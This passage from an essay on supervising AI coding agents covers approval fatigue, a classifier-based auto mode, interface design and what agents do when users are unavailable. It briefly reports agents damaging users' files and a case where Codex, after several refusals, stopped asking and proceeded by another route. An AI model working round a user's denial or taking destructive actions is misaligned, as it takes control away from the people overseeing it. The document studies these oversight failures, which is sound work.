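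So lost minutes are a poor measure of *c*, the burden of asking in the ask-or-guess rule. A user may answer an agent's question, catch up on their own work, and still be worse off. The 2004 result is also a reason to prefer questions that can wait for a break in the user's work. An agent usually can't tell when the user reaches one, but an application can leave the question somewhere the user will look.

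### Approving without reading

For most of Claude Code's history, when it interrupted users, it was usually to ask permission, which it did by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes this as dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. Users approved 97% of these requests. Most commands are safe, so a careful user would also approve most requests, and the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users were careless.

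Better evidence comes from an experiment in which a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers who knew only that it was a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the dangerous command came early in a session, but about 5% when it came after fifty or more other requests.

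The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own code at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual. Those who reached fifty requests may also have been the quickest to click. Anthropic also had an interest in the result because it was promoting a replacement for these requests. But even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would still miss more than half.

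The replacement, auto mode, uses a classifier to check each action and block those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. It blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans on August 14, so the February approval figures reflect habits formed under the older default.

Developers describe their own behavior more favorably. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully. A third said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% said they approved by default. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the point of being faster.

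*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that the way users reviewed actions had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, including some of the same reports, the request showed a command without making its effect clear. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains.

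A written rule such as "ask me before you delete anything" doesn't solve this by itself, because the user can still click "allow" without reading, even if the agent follows the rule perfectly. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Those who could write rules in advance mostly chose "ask", so they still had to make the decisions during the day. Their rules blocked less overreach than approving each action or having a model review it, and people explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

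People seem to pay more attention when asked what they want. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual actions. Part of the difference must be that plans are wrong more often than commands are dangerous. But users can judge a plan against their own purpose, while judging a command takes technical knowledge that a classifier may also have. For example, a classifier can assess whether deleting a folder is dangerous, but it can't determine whether the user wanted fiscal rather than calendar quarters.

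Asking only about serious actions would also help. In its February study, Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public interface were irreversible. An agent that asked permission only for those would ask about once in every 125 actions. Claude judged each action separately for the estimate, so it may miss some whose consequences appear later.

A refusal can also be ambiguous. One of Salerno's interviewees refused several requests from Codex, then noticed that it had stopped asking and carried on another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. A user who clicks "deny" could mean "don't run this command" or "don't do this by any route", and the button doesn't let them specify which.

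### One person with several agents

The burden grows when a developer runs several agents at once, since each question arrives without the others' context. In *ParallelPilot* (2026), 14 developers who regularly worked this way described the effort of keeping track of where each session stood. In a comparison that followed, 16 developers reported that a tool for coordinating sessions helped them recover context more easily and comfortably supervise more sessions. These are impressions of a new tool, so they provide little evidence about whether anyone caught more mistakes.

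Agents can also lose track when they switch between tasks. *Switch-SWE* (2026) tested seven coding agents on unfinished tasks in a single continuous session. They completed 11.5 percentage points fewer of the measured tasks when they had to switch than when they could work without interruption. Adding a program that picked out the relevant history and summarized the state of each task improved one agent system's results by 5.5 to 15.5 points. A user with two unrelated tasks would probably do better to give each its own session.

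### Designing for occasional attention

*Calm Agent* (Jin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) focuses on users who are busy with something else and give a long task a few seconds at a time. A chat window suits them badly because they have to reread the conversation to find out what has happened. The paper proposes keeping a record of the task, separate from the chat, that contains the goal, constraints, current state, available actions and history.

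With the quarterly report, the user could then *check* that the agent has finished two of the four tables, *adjust* the currency with a menu, or *delegate* a new goal by typing "European sales only". If the agent asks about fiscal quarters, its question stays attached to the task. In Orvlet, the researchers' desktop prototype, the question appears at the edge of the screen without moving the cursor out of the document the user is writing. It stays there until the user reads or dismisses it.

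A signal at the edge of the screen lets the user choose when to look, which fits the older finding that people mind interruptions less at natural breaks. It works less well for urgent questions, such as whether to keep a room that a restaurant is about to release, because the user may not look in time. Jin and colleagues say that time-sensitive decisions need stronger signals, but they don't say how an agent should decide which questions need them.

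Nobody has tested whether the design works. The paper has no user study or measurements, only the prototype, a table comparing it with other interfaces, and four scenarios: playing music, showing clocks and a timer, counting a software project's stars, and comparing two share prices. The agent doesn't have to ask the user anything in any of these scenarios. A useful test would give people demanding work of their own, have the agent ask them questions of varying urgency, and measure how long they took to answer and how well they did their own work.

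### When nobody answers

The user will sometimes be asleep, however good the display is. Suppose a developer asks an agent at 11 p.m. to merge two customer databases, then goes to bed. The agent immediately finds that some customers have a different address in each database. The merge takes three hours, and one hour of that work depends on knowing which address to keep. The developer will be back at 7 a.m.

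| What the agent does | When the merged database is ready | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Waits | 10 a.m. | Eight idle hours |
| Does the unaffected work, then waits | 8 a.m. | Six idle hours |
| Keeps the newer address in a separate copy and reports the choice | By 7 a.m. if right, 8 a.m. if wrong | An hour of computing if wrong, and the developer must notice the report |
| Asks a colleague, who replies by 1 a.m. | By 7 a.m. | The colleague's attention and the risk of a wrong answer |

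The most common design for permission requests is to wait for the user to answer. Joshi looked at how five other agent programs handled an unanswered request, and four of them waited indefinitely. (Joshi worked from notes and didn't record the programs' versions.) Alternatives are to send a single reminder and keep waiting, or to refuse automatically after a set time. Automatic refusal keeps the agent moving but makes a decision in the user's name. Joshi also describes a stricter rule for turns that no person started, such as a scheduled nightly job. The program immediately refuses anything that would need approval, so the user has to decide beforehand what the job may do.

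If a program refuses a request automatically because the user is away, it should include that reason in the refusal. Otherwise the model may treat the refusal as the user's decision and drop a step the user wanted. Automatic refusal also works only for permission requests. Not deleting a file is usually a safe default, but a question such as which address to keep has no safe default.

Continuing with unaffected parts saves two hours in the example and risks little, provided the agent can tell which parts are unaffected. If it sorts the customers by region before learning which addresses are right, it may have to sort them again. Claude Code's built-in question also makes continuing harder because it pauses the run. If the agent saves the question until 1 a.m., it could miss a developer who is still awake at 11:05. According to Anthropic's documentation, developers can add their own tools,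 so they could presumably build one that posts the question and lets the agent carry on.

In this example, taking a reversible default is never slower than waiting, because redoing the hour of work takes no longer than doing it for the first time at 7 a.m. This holds only as long as the agent leaves the original databases alone and doesn't mail customers from the new list. The developer also has to learn what the agent assumed. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 42.1% of respondents sometimes reduced or skipped reading an agent's reasoning because they lacked time or energy. A line at the top of the final message, such as "I kept the newer address for 212 customers; the older ones are in this file", is much harder to miss than the same fact halfway down a log.

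A deputy can be the fastest option, and developers can connect Claude Code to the approval or ticketing system their company already uses. But somebody has to be on call, and the strain on Extreme Programming's on-site customers shows how demanding that role can become. The developer should also say in advance what the deputy may decide, because a colleague may know that the newer database holds the current addresses without knowing that the developer wanted to keep both databases.
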